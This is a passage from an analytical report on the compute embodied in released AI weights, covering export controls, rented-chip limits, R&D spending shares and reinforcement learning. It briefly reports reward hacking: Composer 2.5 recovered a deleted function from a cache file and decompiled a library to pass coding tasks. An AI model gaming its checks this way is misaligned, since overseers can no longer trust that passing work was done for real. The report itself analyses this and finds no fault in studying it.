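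Take a run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the withdrawn US control on weights. At 35% utilisation, an H100 performs about 346 trillion operations a second, or 1.25 × 10¹⁸ an hour. The run therefore takes about 80 million chip-hours, which is roughly 9,000 chips working for a year, and costs between $120 million and $240 million. The result is sensitive to utilisation:

| Utilisation | Chip-hours | H100s for one year | Cost at $1.50–3.00 an hour |
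|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 80 million | 9,200 | $120–240 million |
| 25% | 112 million | 12,800 | $170–340 million |
| 15% | 187 million | 21,400 | $280–560 million |
| 10% | 281 million | 32,100 | $420–840 million |

The last row matters for reinforcement learning, in which the model spends much of its time producing attempts and uses the chips less fully. In their main text, Denain and Wu assume 5% to 20% utilization for this kind of training. A real final run mixes pretraining with reinforcement learning, so its average utilization depends on the proportions (see "Reinforcement learning and the compute inside a released model").

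Meta's figures for its largest Llama 3.1 model, released in July 2024, suggest that 35% of peak speed is realistic for a skilled developer with unrestricted chips. Meta reported about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations over 30.84 million H100-hours, which works out to that rate. Developers can also save chip-hours by training at 8-bit precision, which doubles an H100's speed.

These sums, which leave out salaries, data and failed runs, are small for a government and large for all but the biggest AI companies. MiniMax, a Chinese developer that went public in January 2026, spent $141 million on all its research and development compute in the year to September 2025, so a single run of 10²⁶ operations could have used up that budget. For China as a country, the scarce resource is access to 9,000 or 20,000 suitable chips in one place, which is what the controls target. The dollar figures therefore understate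 what a download is worth to a recipient barred from buying the chips.

### What the limit on rented chips allows

The November 2026 rule on rented computing sets its threshold at 12,000,000 TPP, or about 760 H100s. Renting that many chips for a year costs $10–20 million and, at 35% utilisation, provides roughly 8 × 10²⁴ operations.

That is nearly three times the estimated pretraining compute of Kimi K2, but a run of 10²⁶ operations would take twelve years. The threshold therefore allows training on the scale of the strong open-weight models of 2025 and blocks runs more than ten times as large, or at least requires a licence for them.

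The limit applies to each data centre or group of linked data centres, not to each company. Morrison Foerster describes the rule as covering access "to or for companies" headquartered in the embargoed countries, so two Chinese customers who each rent 500 H100s at the same site would probably count together and put its operator over the threshold. But a single Chinese company could rent 700 H100s at each of thirteen separate sites, which together would provide about 10²⁶ operations a year. Linking the sites for one ordinary pretraining run would put them over the threshold, but the company could use them separately to train thirteen smaller models or to run the many independent experiments that precede a large run.

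### Three ways for weights to carry compute abroad

A country that lacks the chips can still get the result of a training run if a developer publishes the weights, one of the country's companies trains the model abroad and copies the weights home, or somebody steals them.

Publication matters to chip controls chiefly when the developer has free access to chips and the recipient does not. This was true of Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, whose weights gave Chinese companies the result of more than 30 million H100-hours of training. OpenAI's gpt-oss and the Allen Institute's Olmo models are other American examples, and Mistral publishes weights in France. But the most capable open-weight models now come mostly from China, including Moonshot's Kimi, Alibaba's Qwen, Z.ai's GLM and DeepSeek's models. DeepSeek's January 2025 release first drew wide attention to Chinese open weights. The House Homeland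 Security Committee (2026) reported in November that companies across the American economy already use Chinese open-weight models, and that the United States has no competitive open-weight alternative at the price and performance customers want.

This change of origin weakens the argument as a criticism of US policy towards China. When Moonshot publishes a model, other Chinese organisations, perhaps including the armed forces, gain it, but China as a whole gains no training run that it had not already carried out. Companies in Russia or Iran, which US rules also cut off from advanced chips, do gain something, as do American companies, which the export controls do not restrict. Chinese companies could also release fewer models in future. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) notes that Xi Jinping called in a July speech for both encouraging open source and keeping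 AI secure and controllable, and concludes that Beijing has not settled on a balance. *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier* (Fedasiuk, 2026) expects China's most powerful models to stop being freely downloadable.

A Chinese company can also train a model abroad and bring the weights home without publishing them. It could rent chips in Malaysia, for example, send its data and code there, train the model and copy the weights back, without the chips ever entering China. The US control list no longer covers the weights, since the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) removed its only entry for them in November 2026. BIS presented its rule on rented computing as a way to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the chip restrictions, so the rule targets this practice at the training stage. Only developers from restricted countries have a reason to use it.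 Denain and Wu found that MiniMax rents all its research compute from cloud providers and that Z.ai relies mainly on outside suppliers, but this does not establish which country the machines are in.

A strong Chinese model is not in itself evidence of training abroad, because Chinese companies also train at home on chips that American law allowed them to buy. Tencent's documentation says the company, a large Chinese internet firm, trained the open-weight model described in Gupta et al. (2024) on H20s. NVIDIA designed the H20 to comply with the export rules, and it is slower than the H100 but has more memory. Other chips arrive illegally. In a case that Gomes cites, the US Justice Department announced in December 2025 that it had broken up a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. If each chip cost $30,000, that would be about 5,000 chips, enough for about 6 ×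 10²⁵ operations a year at 35% utilisation, or seven times what the threshold for rented chips allows at one site.

Theft concerns the closed models of companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which are the strongest and probably embody the most compute. *CloakLM* explains that these models are more exposed in use than in training, because developers usually train on a few tightly controlled clusters but serve customers from rented chips and shared data centres in many places, and the weights stay the same through millions of requests. In 2024 the research organisation RAND proposed 167 security measures for protecting weights, as *Model-Native Computing Architecture* notes. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that security strong enough to resist the most capable states could take many years to build. A thief can keep the weights private,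 so the developer may never learn that a rival has them. The House committee found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models, but this finding concerns distillation, in which a developer trains on another model's answers without obtaining its weights (see "Training new models on the outputs of open-weight models").

### Continued training from a released model

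A recipient can resume training from the weights, add its own data and pay only for the additional operations. If a company downloads a model that took 10²⁶ operations and trains it for another 5 × 10²⁴, the result embodies 1.05 × 10²⁶, of which the company has supplied less than a twentieth. At 35% utilisation, its share takes about 4 million chip-hours and costs $6–12 million, and 760 rented H100s could complete it in about seven months. The practice dates back at least to March 2023. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) recounts that somebody leaked Meta's first LLaMA weights, which Meta had offered only to approved researchers, and outsiders soon built many derivative models on them. According to *America's Open-Model Paradox*, an essay from Sequoia Capital, a venture capital firm that invests in AI, Western developers increasingly use each new Qwen, Kimi, GLM or DeepSeek model as the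 base for their own training. If the Chinese companies stopped publishing, these developers would keep the versions they had downloaded, but they would have to find another base or carry out the next large pretraining run themselves.

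## Experiments, data and know-how that the weights file leaves out

A developer that has to carry out its own large pretraining run must first choose the number of layers and experts, the mixture of text, and how far to adjust the weights at each step. Developers make many of these choices by running experiments, which also use chips. R&D compute is all the computing used to make models, including final training runs, experiments, generating synthetic data (training text that a model writes) and training models that the developer never releases.

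In a typical experiment, the developer trains several small versions of a design, plots how error falls as model size increases, and extrapolates to the size of the planned run. It repeats this for each change worth testing, because a change that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one. If the final run takes 10²⁶ operations and each trial takes 1% of that, a hundred trials use as much compute as the final run.

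### How much R&D compute goes into final runs

Companies rarely publish how they divide their compute. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, and only about a tenth of that on the final training runs of released models such as GPT-4.5. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 and reported their R&D compute spending in their filings. Denain and Wu used the filings to check whether OpenAI's split was unusual.

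A developer pays for a model's compute some months before releasing it, so the comparison matches a year of spending with the models released in a year that began one quarter later. For MiniMax, it matches spending from October 2024 to September 2025 with the models released in 2025. For Z.ai, it matches spending from July 2024 to June 2025 with the models released from October 2024 to September 2025.

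They then used their cost formula to convert each model's training operations, taken mostly from Epoch AI's database, to dollars. They added up these costs and divided by R&D spending to get the share that went to training the models.

Nobody outside the companies knows the exact utilisation or price or, for some models, the number of operations. So Denain and Wu drew plausible values at random 50,000 times and looked at the spread of results. In each draw, they applied one utilisation and one price to all the models, because they think both depend mostly on the market and the period. Drawing a separate price for each model would have let errors cancel out and made the result look more precise than it was.

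| Developer | Period of spending | R&D compute | Share spent on final runs | Final runs | R&D compute per dollar of final run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million | $10.40 |
| MiniMax | October 2024 – September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million | $4.40 |
| Z.ai | July 2024 – June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million | $8.10 |

All three spent most of their R&D compute on work other than the final training runs of released models, although OpenAI's budget was more than twenty times the size of the others'.

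### How firm the shares are

These are shares of spending, and the shares of operations are probably different. Final runs may account for a good deal more of the operations than of the spending, because chips in a final run stay busy, while chips used for experiments stand idle between jobs, during debugging and after failures. If a developer spent 10% of its budget on final runs at 30% utilisation and the rest on experiments at 10%, the final runs would account for 25% of the operations.

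MiniMax's figure depends heavily on one product, a video generator called Hailuo 02. Denain and Wu estimate that training it cost between $5 million and $51 million, with a median of $18 million, or about 40% of MiniMax's spending on final runs. They find this plausible because Hailuo products brought in 32.7% of the company's revenue. Excluding Hailuo's training lowers MiniMax's share to 12.2%, close to the other two companies', but this is too low because the total still includes Hailuo's research. If training Hailuo 02 cost $51 million, final runs would make up just under half of MiniMax's R&D compute.

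The sources also disagree about the period covered. In a separate breakdown of company spending, Epoch AI puts MiniMax's R&D compute at $142 million for the first three quarters of 2025, while Denain and Wu give nearly the same amount for four quarters. If the shorter period is right, MiniMax spent more than $141 million over the full year, and the share for final runs is below 22.6%.

The estimated share for Z.ai could be too high or too low. Its R&D figure includes only fees to outside suppliers and omits the cost of its own machines, so the true share may be lower. But the same breakdown puts Z.ai's spending at $183 million for the first half of 2025, which leaves only about $33 million of the $216 million for the half-year before. Because spending rose so steeply, assuming a two-quarter delay between paying for a model and releasing it would match the same models to much less spending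 and produce a higher share.

Denain and Wu also give two utilisation ranges for reinforcement learning, 5% to 20% in their main text and 1% to 10% in the appendix. Around the middle of the lower range, the same operations cost about three times as much. The choice of range matters more as developers do more reinforcement learning (see "Reinforcement learning and the compute inside a released model").

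### Newer figures from Anthropic

Anthropic published its IPO prospectus on October 26, 2026. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that the company spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of the year, most of it on R&D and less than a third on serving customers. These figures do not separate final runs from experiments. If R&D compute cost $6 billion, and final runs took a share of it similar to that at the three companies in the table, those runs would have cost between $0.6 billion and $1.4 billion in six months. The rest of Anthropic's R&D compute would have cost more than ten times what MiniMax and Z.ai together spent on R&D compute in a year.

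Anthropic's compute cost $5.6 billion in the second quarter, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) puts the third quarter at nearly $10 billion, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

Research has not always taken such a large share of compute. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025, though it relies on press reports and calls the estimates somewhat speculative. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between R&D and inference in 2025, after giving R&D a larger share in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI chip users explorer*.

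### Why the file holds both more and less than its final run

Embodied compute leaves out experiments, so on one reading it understates what a developer gives away. The developer chose each feature of a published design by testing it against alternatives, and the recipient gets the result without paying for those tests. The table suggests that developers spent four to ten dollars on R&D compute for every dollar they spent on a final run. At 35% utilisation, a run of 10²⁶ operations costs $120–240 million, so the R&D compute behind it might have cost $0.5–2.5 billion.

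That figure is an upper limit at best. The same experiments also guide the developer's later models, and some of the money goes to models it never releases or to research that leads nowhere. If a developer publishes five models from one research programme, attributing the programme's full cost to each model counts the same spending five times.

On the other reading, the recipient gets less than the developer gets from the final run, because it has the finished model but not the knowledge of how it was developed. Kimi K3's file shows that Moonshot used 896 experts per layer. It doesn't show which other designs Moonshot tried and dropped, how K3 would have performed with 400 experts, or whether 896 would still be a good choice for a model three times as large. An engineer who watched the experiments would have a fair idea of the answers, but a company that only downloads the file has to repeat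 some of the experiments.

Which of these readings applies depends on what the recipient wants to do. A hospital or military unit that uses a model to summarise documents benefits from every experiment that improved it, without needing to know how they went. A company that wants to train a better model needs the knowledge behind the design, only part of which is in the file.

Chips still constrain the second kind of recipient after the download. If MiniMax and Z.ai are a guide, a developer needs three to seven dollars of other R&D compute for each dollar of compute in the final training run, and a weights file provides no chips for that work. The US rule on rented computing restricts this work less than final runs, because a developer can run separate experiments at unlinked sites.

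### What a recipient can recover from a release

The architecture is the easiest part to recover. Software needs the number of layers, their width and the way work is divided among the experts to run the model, so the developer publishes these details along with the weights. The list of tokens hints at the intended languages, since developers usually set aside more tokens for the languages they care about. An outsider can often tell whether one model began as a copy of another by comparing their weights files, because fine-tuning changes most weights only slightly.

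Technical reports add some of the training choices, such as how many tokens Moonshot used to pretrain Kimi K2 and the outline of K3's post-training. Another developer could copy that outline but would still have to build the practice tasks itself.

The data is much harder to recover. Each passage in the training text changes the same set of numbers, and the finished file contains only the accumulated result. The file is also too small to allow a full recovery. At about four bytes per token, K2's training text would come to some 60 terabytes, while a trillion weights at 8 bits each take up one terabyte. Outsiders can sometimes identify a few sources by getting a model to reproduce passages that appeared often in its training data, but they cannot work out from this what proportion of the text was code or Chinese, which pages the developer filtered out, or in what order the developer trained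 on the rest.

Training data is probably among the most valuable things missing from the weights file. Open-weight developers publish their architectures and borrow from each other, so differences in quality between their models must come largely from data and post-training. An outsider with the weights files of K2 and K3 can see how the designs differ, but not how much of K3's gain in scaling efficiency came from the design and how much from better training text.

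A fully open model such as Olmo fills many of these gaps, so people may learn more about training models from it than from K3, although K3 is far more capable.

Some know-how is never written down because the people who have it would struggle to put it into words. An experienced engineer may recognise that a sudden jump in a model's error will pass by itself, where a beginner would stop the run and lose a week. Economists call this tacit knowledge, and it mostly spreads when people change jobs or work together. Companies pay a lot for it. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay about whether Chinese and open-model developers can compete with the leaders, puts the pay of junior research scientists at around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. The gap is still about twofold after adjusting for the cost of living. The essay also notes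 that most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

### How long it took to copy AlphaFold 2

In a well-documented case from biology, outsiders rebuilt an AI system from a partial description. The system, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks. It won the 2020 round of CASP, a competition to predict protein structures that laboratories have measured but not yet published. DeepMind did not publish the system's details until months later.

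A small academic team set out to build a model similar to DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which the team named RoseTTAFold. According to Epoch AI, the team knew that AlphaFold 2 worked directly from sets of related protein sequences to a finished structure. It also knew that the model used attention, the mechanism by which language models relate tokens to one another, and a component designed to handle rotations in space. The team did not know the exact architecture, the scoring that guided training or the training techniques, which DeepMind revealed in a paper on July 15, 2021, the same day that RoseTTAFold came out.

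The academics' copy, RoseTTAFold, took about seven months and was somewhat worse than AlphaFold 2. Epoch AI puts the average scores on the competition's proteins at 80.3% for RoseTTAFold and 90.2% for AlphaFold 2, on a measure of how closely the predicted shape matches the real one. RoseTTAFold used less compute, an estimated 1.4 × 10²¹ operations compared with 3 × 10²¹ for AlphaFold 2. The academics evidently got most of the way by knowing the outline of a working system, and the details they lacked may account for much of the ten-point gap.

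Someone trying to copy a leading open-weight language model would start with the complete architecture and a working example, which the academics lacked. But the academics trained their final model on 64 chips in four weeks, so they could try again if something went wrong. Kimi K2's pretraining took roughly 2,000 times as many operations, and few companies could repeat a run of that size several times to find out which data mixture Moonshot had used.

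Ideas have spread faster among AI companies. After OpenAI announced o1, its first "reasoning" model, several other developers released their own within months. Epoch AI has heard, only by word of mouth, that Anthropic reproduced the method within about two weeks of the announcement. OpenAI had published little about how it trained o1, so knowing that such a model was possible may have helped other developers a great deal. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners managed once someone had shown it could be done.

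### Whether copied ideas can close a tenfold compute gap

Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Epoch AI's essay concludes that a developer that far behind probably can't make up the difference by using its compute more efficiently. Its reasoning is that if an idea makes everyone's compute twice as productive, a company with a tenth of the compute is still behind by the same factor, so copying ideas closes the gap only if followers gain more from them than leaders do.

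Epoch AI doubts that they do, partly because ideas travel in both directions. Leading developers read academic papers and can study open models, and researchers move from small laboratories to large ones as well as from large to small. A Chinese company that publishes its architecture therefore also helps Anthropic and OpenAI.

Even a company that understood a rival's method on the day of release would need perhaps three months to train a new model with it, while the rival moved ahead. Epoch AI also doesn't expect followers to catch up through their own inventions, because testing whether an idea works at scale takes a lot of compute, and some of the best ideas, such as the transformer design behind modern language models, bring larger gains to those who train larger models. OpenAI and Google, which have a lot of compute, developed many of the most important methods.

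Epoch AI's evidence from company accounts is less convincing. As it points out, MiniMax and Z.ai still spend much more on experiments than on final runs, so copying has not removed their need to experiment. But this doesn't show how much copying has saved them. A company that gets ten ideas for free may spend the savings on testing ten others, leaving the share for final runs unchanged. Denain and Wu looked for a difference between leaders and followers and found only a weak one. MiniMax's share for final runs is higher than OpenAI's, as one would expect of a company that can skip some experiments, but Z.ai's is about the same. Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the matter.

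The best evidence on the other side is that the followers have stayed close. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained R1, its reasoning model of January 2025, with 4 × 10²⁴ operations, and its speculative guess for o1 is 4 × 10²⁵. If both figures are right, DeepSeek came close to OpenAI on at least some tests with a tenth of the training compute. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months since January, a gap only slightly wider than in the previous October. Lambert estimated that Moonshot's K3, released in July, lagged by three to five months.

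Savings from different sources can also multiply. Epoch AI thinks training on a stronger model's answers may cut the compute needed several-fold (see "Training new models on the outputs of open-weight models"). If that saved a factor of three and copied methods saved another factor of three, the combined ninefold saving would nearly cover a tenfold gap in compute. Epoch AI doesn't rule out that followers could close the gap, especially after a breakthrough on the scale of reasoning models.

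Part of the disagreement is over what counts as keeping up. Epoch AI asks whether followers can match or overtake the leaders. But a government that wants a capable model for its own use may be content to get one four months late. Copying is better suited to that goal, since a follower can wait to see which methods succeed. Epoch AI's argument is more reassuring to a government that wants to deny a rival the newest capabilities, provided that a four-month delay matters.

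The size of the gap is also uncertain, because Chinese companies may have smuggled or rented more chips than their accounts suggest. Epoch AI thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much over the next two or three years, because of export controls and because it is hard to expand Chinese chip production quickly. It says the gap could widen soon as American companies build data centres with millions of chips. Tang Jie of Z.ai has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may already be widening.

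## Reinforcement learning and the compute inside a released model

Since OpenAI released o1 in 2024, AI companies have put a growing share of their compute into reinforcement learning (RL). A released model's weights can therefore embody much more compute than pretraining alone used. RL also uses chips differently from pretraining, so the number of operations in a final run is now a less reliable guide to how many chips another developer would need to repeat it.

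### From an attempt to a change in the weights

In RL the model writes several attempts at the same task, a program scores them, and the training software compares them and updates the weights to favour the better attempts.

In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) had their model write 16 attempts at each of 48 problems, 768 in all, before every update. If 4 of the 16 attempts at a problem are correct and score 1, while the others score 0, the average is 0.25. Subtracting that average from each score gives each correct attempt a strength of +0.75 in the update and each wrong one −0.25. If all 16 attempts are right, or all are wrong, every score equals the average and the problem contributes nothing to the update. Developers therefore need tasks that the model can solve some of the time, and harder ones as it improves.

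Good tasks take work to make. Cursor, which sells a code editor with a built-in AI programmer, makes some by having an AI agent delete a feature from a working program. The model then has to write the feature again, and the program's own tests provide the score. One attempt may run to hundreds of thousands of tokens with a single score at the end, so the score reveals little about where the attempt went wrong. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a partial remedy. If the model tried to use a tool that did not exist, Cursor inserts a list of the available tools at that point, records how the model's probabilities change, and trains the model to produce the better probabilities without the list.

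### Where the chip time goes

By the rule of thumb used earlier, training on a token takes about six operations per active parameter, and generating one takes two. In RL, the model first writes an attempt and then trains on it, so each token takes about eight. Generation therefore accounts for a quarter of the operations in RL, or somewhat more if the developer discards some attempts.

Generation takes up much more of the chips' time than the weight updates do. In pretraining the text already exists, so a chip can process thousands of tokens at once. In generation each token depends on the one before it, and the arithmetic units spend most of their time waiting for weights to arrive from memory. This is why Denain and Wu assumed 5% to 20% utilisation for RL, against 15% to 35% for pretraining. If the updates run at 35% of peak speed and RL as a whole averages 10%, the chips spend almost 80%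 of their time generating, at about 3% of peak speed. Most RL compute is therefore inference when measured by chip time, although most of the operations happen in the updates.

According to *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, the virtual machines on which Kimi K3 practiced programming tasks can spend about 98% of their time waiting for the model's computation. Moonshot therefore chose machines that it could pause and resume in a fraction of a second, and that used no processor time or memory while paused.

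Generation suits weaker and more scattered chips better than pretraining does. The chips in a pretraining run must combine their corrections after every step, which requires very fast connections between them. A group of chips that generates attempts needs only the current weights and a task, and it sends back text. Generation speed depends heavily on memory, which total processing performance (TPP) does not measure. A chip like the H20, which has less arithmetic speed than the H100 but more memory, is therefore at less of a disadvantage in generation than in pretraining.

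RL also tolerates some delay. Khatri and colleagues compared two ways of dividing the work between chips that generate and chips that update the weights. In one, the generators finish a large batch before the updates begin. In the other, the generators work continuously and switch to new weights whenever these arrive, and the updating chips wait only if they get too many steps ahead. Both reached about the same final performance, but the continuous method used less compute because fewer chips stood idle. It worked best when the updating chips could get up to eight updates ahead.

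Scattering has limits, however. Every group of generating chips has to hold the whole model, which for K3 means well over a terabyte, and has to receive new weights every few updates. Sending a trillion weights at 8 bits each takes more than two hours over a one-gigabit line and 80 seconds over a hundred-gigabit one, so distant sites need either very fast connections or a way to send only part of the change.

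### RL's growing share of training compute

The first reasoning models used little RL. DeepSeek made the experimental R1-Zero by applying RL directly to its V3 base model, which took 100,000 H800-hours, or 3.75% of the pretraining compute, according to Khatri and colleagues. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* had used a much higher estimate for the closely related R1 of 6 × 10²³ operations, about 20% of the figure for V3. That estimate assumed two trillion tokens of attempts, which gives the same total when multiplied by R1's 37 billion active parameters and eight operations per parameter.

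The published chip-hours are too few for that many operations. Even at full 16-bit speed, 100,000 H800-hours yield only 3.6 × 10²³ operations, and at 5% to 20% utilisation they yield 2 to 7 × 10²², or roughly 1% to 2% of V3's pretraining compute. R1 and R1-Zero were not trained in exactly the same way, but this would hardly explain a difference of eightfold or more.

RL compute then grew quickly. OpenAI showed a tenfold increase between o1 and o3, which came out four months apart. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that another year at that rate would bring RL compute level with the largest total training runs, after which it could grow only as fast as they did, about fourfold a year. xAI seems to have been the first company to use as much compute for RL as for pretraining. Its chart at the July 2025 launch of Grok 4 showed the two about equal. The philosopher Toby Ord, who discusses the chart in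 *How Well Does RL Scale?*, thought in October 2025 that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were close to the same point.

Over this period, pretraining became a worse guide to what a model could do. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI used one base model, GPT-4o, for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, and attributes 18 months of improvement to post-training. If OpenAI had published the weights of all three, they would have embodied the same pretraining run but very different amounts of RL.

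Figures for 2026 are less complete, partly because developers describe RL in units that cannot be converted into operations. Moonshot's count of 51.2 million virtual machines for K3, for example, includes evaluation as well as training and does not show how many tokens the model wrote. Some developers still do little post-training. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) gives about 8.5 trillion training tokens for a 688-billion-parameter South Korean model, 8.2 trillion of them for pretraining.

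Cursor has gone furthest in the other direction, using another company's base. It built its coding model Composer 2 by training Moonshot's published Kimi K2.5 further on a large body of text, mostly code, and then running RL. Digital Applied (2026) quotes Cursor's Lee Robinson as saying that only about a quarter of the compute in the final model came from the base. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) reports his figure as a quarter of the pretraining, which would be a different claim. For Composer 2.5, which started from the same base, Cursor's own share rose to about 85%, according to Creeta's *Composer 2.5 hits near-frontier at 60 lower spend*, which takes the figure from Cursor's launch graphic.

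If K2.5's base took 3 × 10²⁴ operations, as K2's pretraining did, then Cursor added about 9 × 10²⁴ for Composer 2 and 1.7 × 10²⁵ for Composer 2.5. The true numbers are probably higher, because Moonshot also trained K2.5 on images. These figures include Cursor's extra pretraining as well as its RL. Cursor therefore used several times as much compute on each model as Moonshot used to train the base.

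### What more RL compute buys

For pretraining, researchers can predict a large model's error fairly well from small runs. Khatri and colleagues set out to do the same for RL, in a study that used more than 400,000 hours on NVIDIA's GB200 chips. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems, set aside 1,000 problems that it never practised on, and every 100 updates measured what fraction of 16 attempts at each of these was correct. They found that the pass rate R follows an S-shaped curve as the compute C grows:

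R = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B)

Here R₀ is the starting pass rate, A is the ceiling the model approaches, C_mid is the compute at which it has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. If B is 1, reaching 90% of the possible gain takes nine times C_mid, and reaching 99% takes 99 times C_mid.

The predictions were accurate over the range the study tested. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 chip-hours of their longest run, and the results up to 100,000 chip-hours followed it closely. For a larger mixture-of-experts model, they predicted the results at 45,000 chip-hours from the first 16,000.

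The ceiling depended on the method, so extra compute could not make up for a bad one. Doing the last step of the network's arithmetic at 32 bits raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Replacement compute therefore depends partly on what a developer knows. One who knows about the precision problem might need only modest compute to match the released model, while one who does not might never match it, however long the training runs.

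A later study, *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), points out that few developers have enough compute to reach the flat part of the curve. In the range where most of them work, a simpler rule fits about as well: each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. In mathematics, both rules reliably predicted results at up to twice the compute of the runs used to fit them. They predicted less well in coding and planning, where training is noisier. A twofold increase is small compared with the tenfold steps that companies take between models.

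Ord finds the evidence on scaling RL discouraging. On OpenAI's chart for o1, a hundredfold increase in RL compute raised the score on AIME, a mathematics competition, from about 33% to 66%, while a hundredfold increase in the compute used to answer raised it from about 20% to 80%. From this and similar charts, he concludes that ten times more RL compute improves performance about as much as letting the model think three times as long. He estimates that an improvement like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take roughly a million times more RL compute. Developers accepted such poor returns when RL used very little compute, because a tenfold increase still added little to the total. Once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, another tenfold increase multiplies total training compute by 5.5.

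Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the evidence for these rates is thin, because OpenAI's charts have few points and omit the numbers on the horizontal axis. Methods have also improved since o1. Khatri and colleagues' recipe raised the pass rate more than twice as fast per tenfold increase in compute as DeepSeek's published method, though in runs much smaller than OpenAI's. Epoch AI adds that RL enables models to do some tasks they could not have done before, however long they thought, but agrees that the gains come largely through longer answers. A recipient of a heavily RL-trained model therefore still has to pay to run it (see "The chips needed to run a released model").

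### Two versions of one model

The table illustrates how much RL can add to a release, using two versions of a hypothetical model that needed 10²⁵ operations for pretraining. RL takes 20% as many operations as pretraining in one version and the same number in the other. The table shows how many H100s would finish each stage in 90 days, assuming 35% utilisation for pretraining and 10% for RL.

| Stage | Operations | H100-hours | H100s for 90 days |
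|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 10²⁵ | 8.0 million | 3,700 |
| RL at 20% of pretraining | 2 × 10²⁴ | 5.6 million | 2,600 |
| RL at 100% of pretraining | 10²⁵ | 28.1 million | 13,000 |

Embodied compute is 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations with the smaller RL stage and 2 × 10²⁵ with the larger one, an increase of two-thirds. Chip-hours rise by a factor of 2.7, from 13.6 million to 36.1 million. That factor depends on chip utilisation during RL, and is 2 at 20% utilisation and 3.3 at 5%.

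The chips do not all have to be in one place. In the version with the larger RL stage, generation would use about 10,200 of the 13,000 chips and the updates about 2,800, if the updates again run at 35%. The updates need tight connections, but they would take fewer chips than the pretraining cluster. Under the November 2026 rule on rented computing, a Chinese company could in principle spread the generation over fourteen foreign sites of just under 760 H100s each. But BIS counts linked data centres as one, and it might well treat these sites as linked because they would keep receiving new weights and sending back attempts.

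### Whether a release carries the benefit of RL

When a developer publishes the RL-trained version of a model, a recipient saves more than it would have with a 2024 release. In the example with equal stages, repeating RL would take more than three times as many chip-hours as repeating pretraining, and the recipient can skip both. It also doesn't have to build the tasks or the machines that score them.

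Moonshot's K3 combines the RL of nine teacher models in a single file. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* explains that Moonshot trained the teachers by starting with the largest allowance of tokens per problem, then lowering it to get versions that reason more briefly. The final model then generated its own attempts, and Moonshot scored each token by the probability the matching teacher assigned it. Whoever downloads K3 gets the combined result of the teachers' RL, but it is unclear whether the teachers' operations belong to K3's embodied compute. The figure includes all of their RL if they count as part of the final training run, but only the last stage if they count as unreleased models, which would greatly understate the compute behind the file.

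One objection is that operations spent on RL may produce narrow abilities. Cursor trained Composer 2 for software engineering only, and Epoch AI called it highly uncertain how well RL for reasoning transfers beyond mathematics and coding to fields where answers are harder to check. Models also find ways to get a high score without doing the task. During training, Composer 2.5 once recovered the definition of a deleted function from a leftover cache file, and once decompiled a program library to reconstruct the code it was supposed to write. Such attempts use as many operations as legitimate ones, and all of these operations count toward embodied compute.

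The evidence is mixed on whether RL's gains are narrow within a field. Some researchers hold that RL mostly makes a model more likely to choose answers it could already find, which improves its average attempt but not the best of many. However, *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) reports that both the average and the best attempts kept improving throughout training. The tests used coding tasks like those the model had practised, so they do not show whether the gains extend to other subjects.

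A recipient can also do the RL itself. Cursor's models are the best-known example. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), Moonshot welcomed them and said that Cursor worked through an authorised commercial partner. Applied Compute, which trains models for customers, sells a service for training K3 further. *Frontier-scale RL with Kimi K3* (Feng and Bertoncini, 2026) describes how the company trained a coding agent this way. K3's size put great strain on its training, communication and storage systems.

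RL on a smaller base model can fit within what export rules allow. A run like R1-Zero's would take 760 H100s less than six days. NVIDIA's Llama-Nemotron Ultra, which started from Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, took 140,000 H100-hours of RL, or about eight days on the same chips. NVIDIA had first trained it on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, so its RL stage is a poor guide to how much compute a developer without such a teacher would need.

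Developers who run RL on a released base still need large pretraining runs, because the quality of the base affects what RL can achieve. Cursor gave three copies of a smaller open model increasing amounts of extra pretraining on code, then put each through an identical RL run. The copies that predicted code better also scored higher after RL. According to genaiassembling, Moonshot makes a related argument in its K3 report. Open-weight developers had pushed RL and longer reasoning quickly while most of their models stayed near a trillion parameters, and Moonshot expected them to converge while the best closed models pulled further ahead. Cursor seems to have reached a similar conclusion, announcing in May 2026 that it was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times more total compute.

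### Publishing the base and keeping the rest

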